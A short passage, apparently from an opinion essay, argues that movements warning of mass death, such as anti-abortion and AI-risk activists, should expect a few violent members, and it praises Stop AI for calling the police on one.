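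Rejecting violence also doesn't show that activists are insincere. Millions of Americans believe that abortion kills children on an enormous scale, and nearly all of them respond by voting, praying and protesting. But anti-abortion extremists in the United States have murdered at least 11 people since 1993. It seems that almost everyone who believes mass death is happening or coming stays peaceful, and that a very small number become dangerous. A movement that tells its members everyone may soon die has to expect some of those dangerous people to join it. Calling the police, as Stop AI did, is a better way to deal with them than issuing a statement after an attack.
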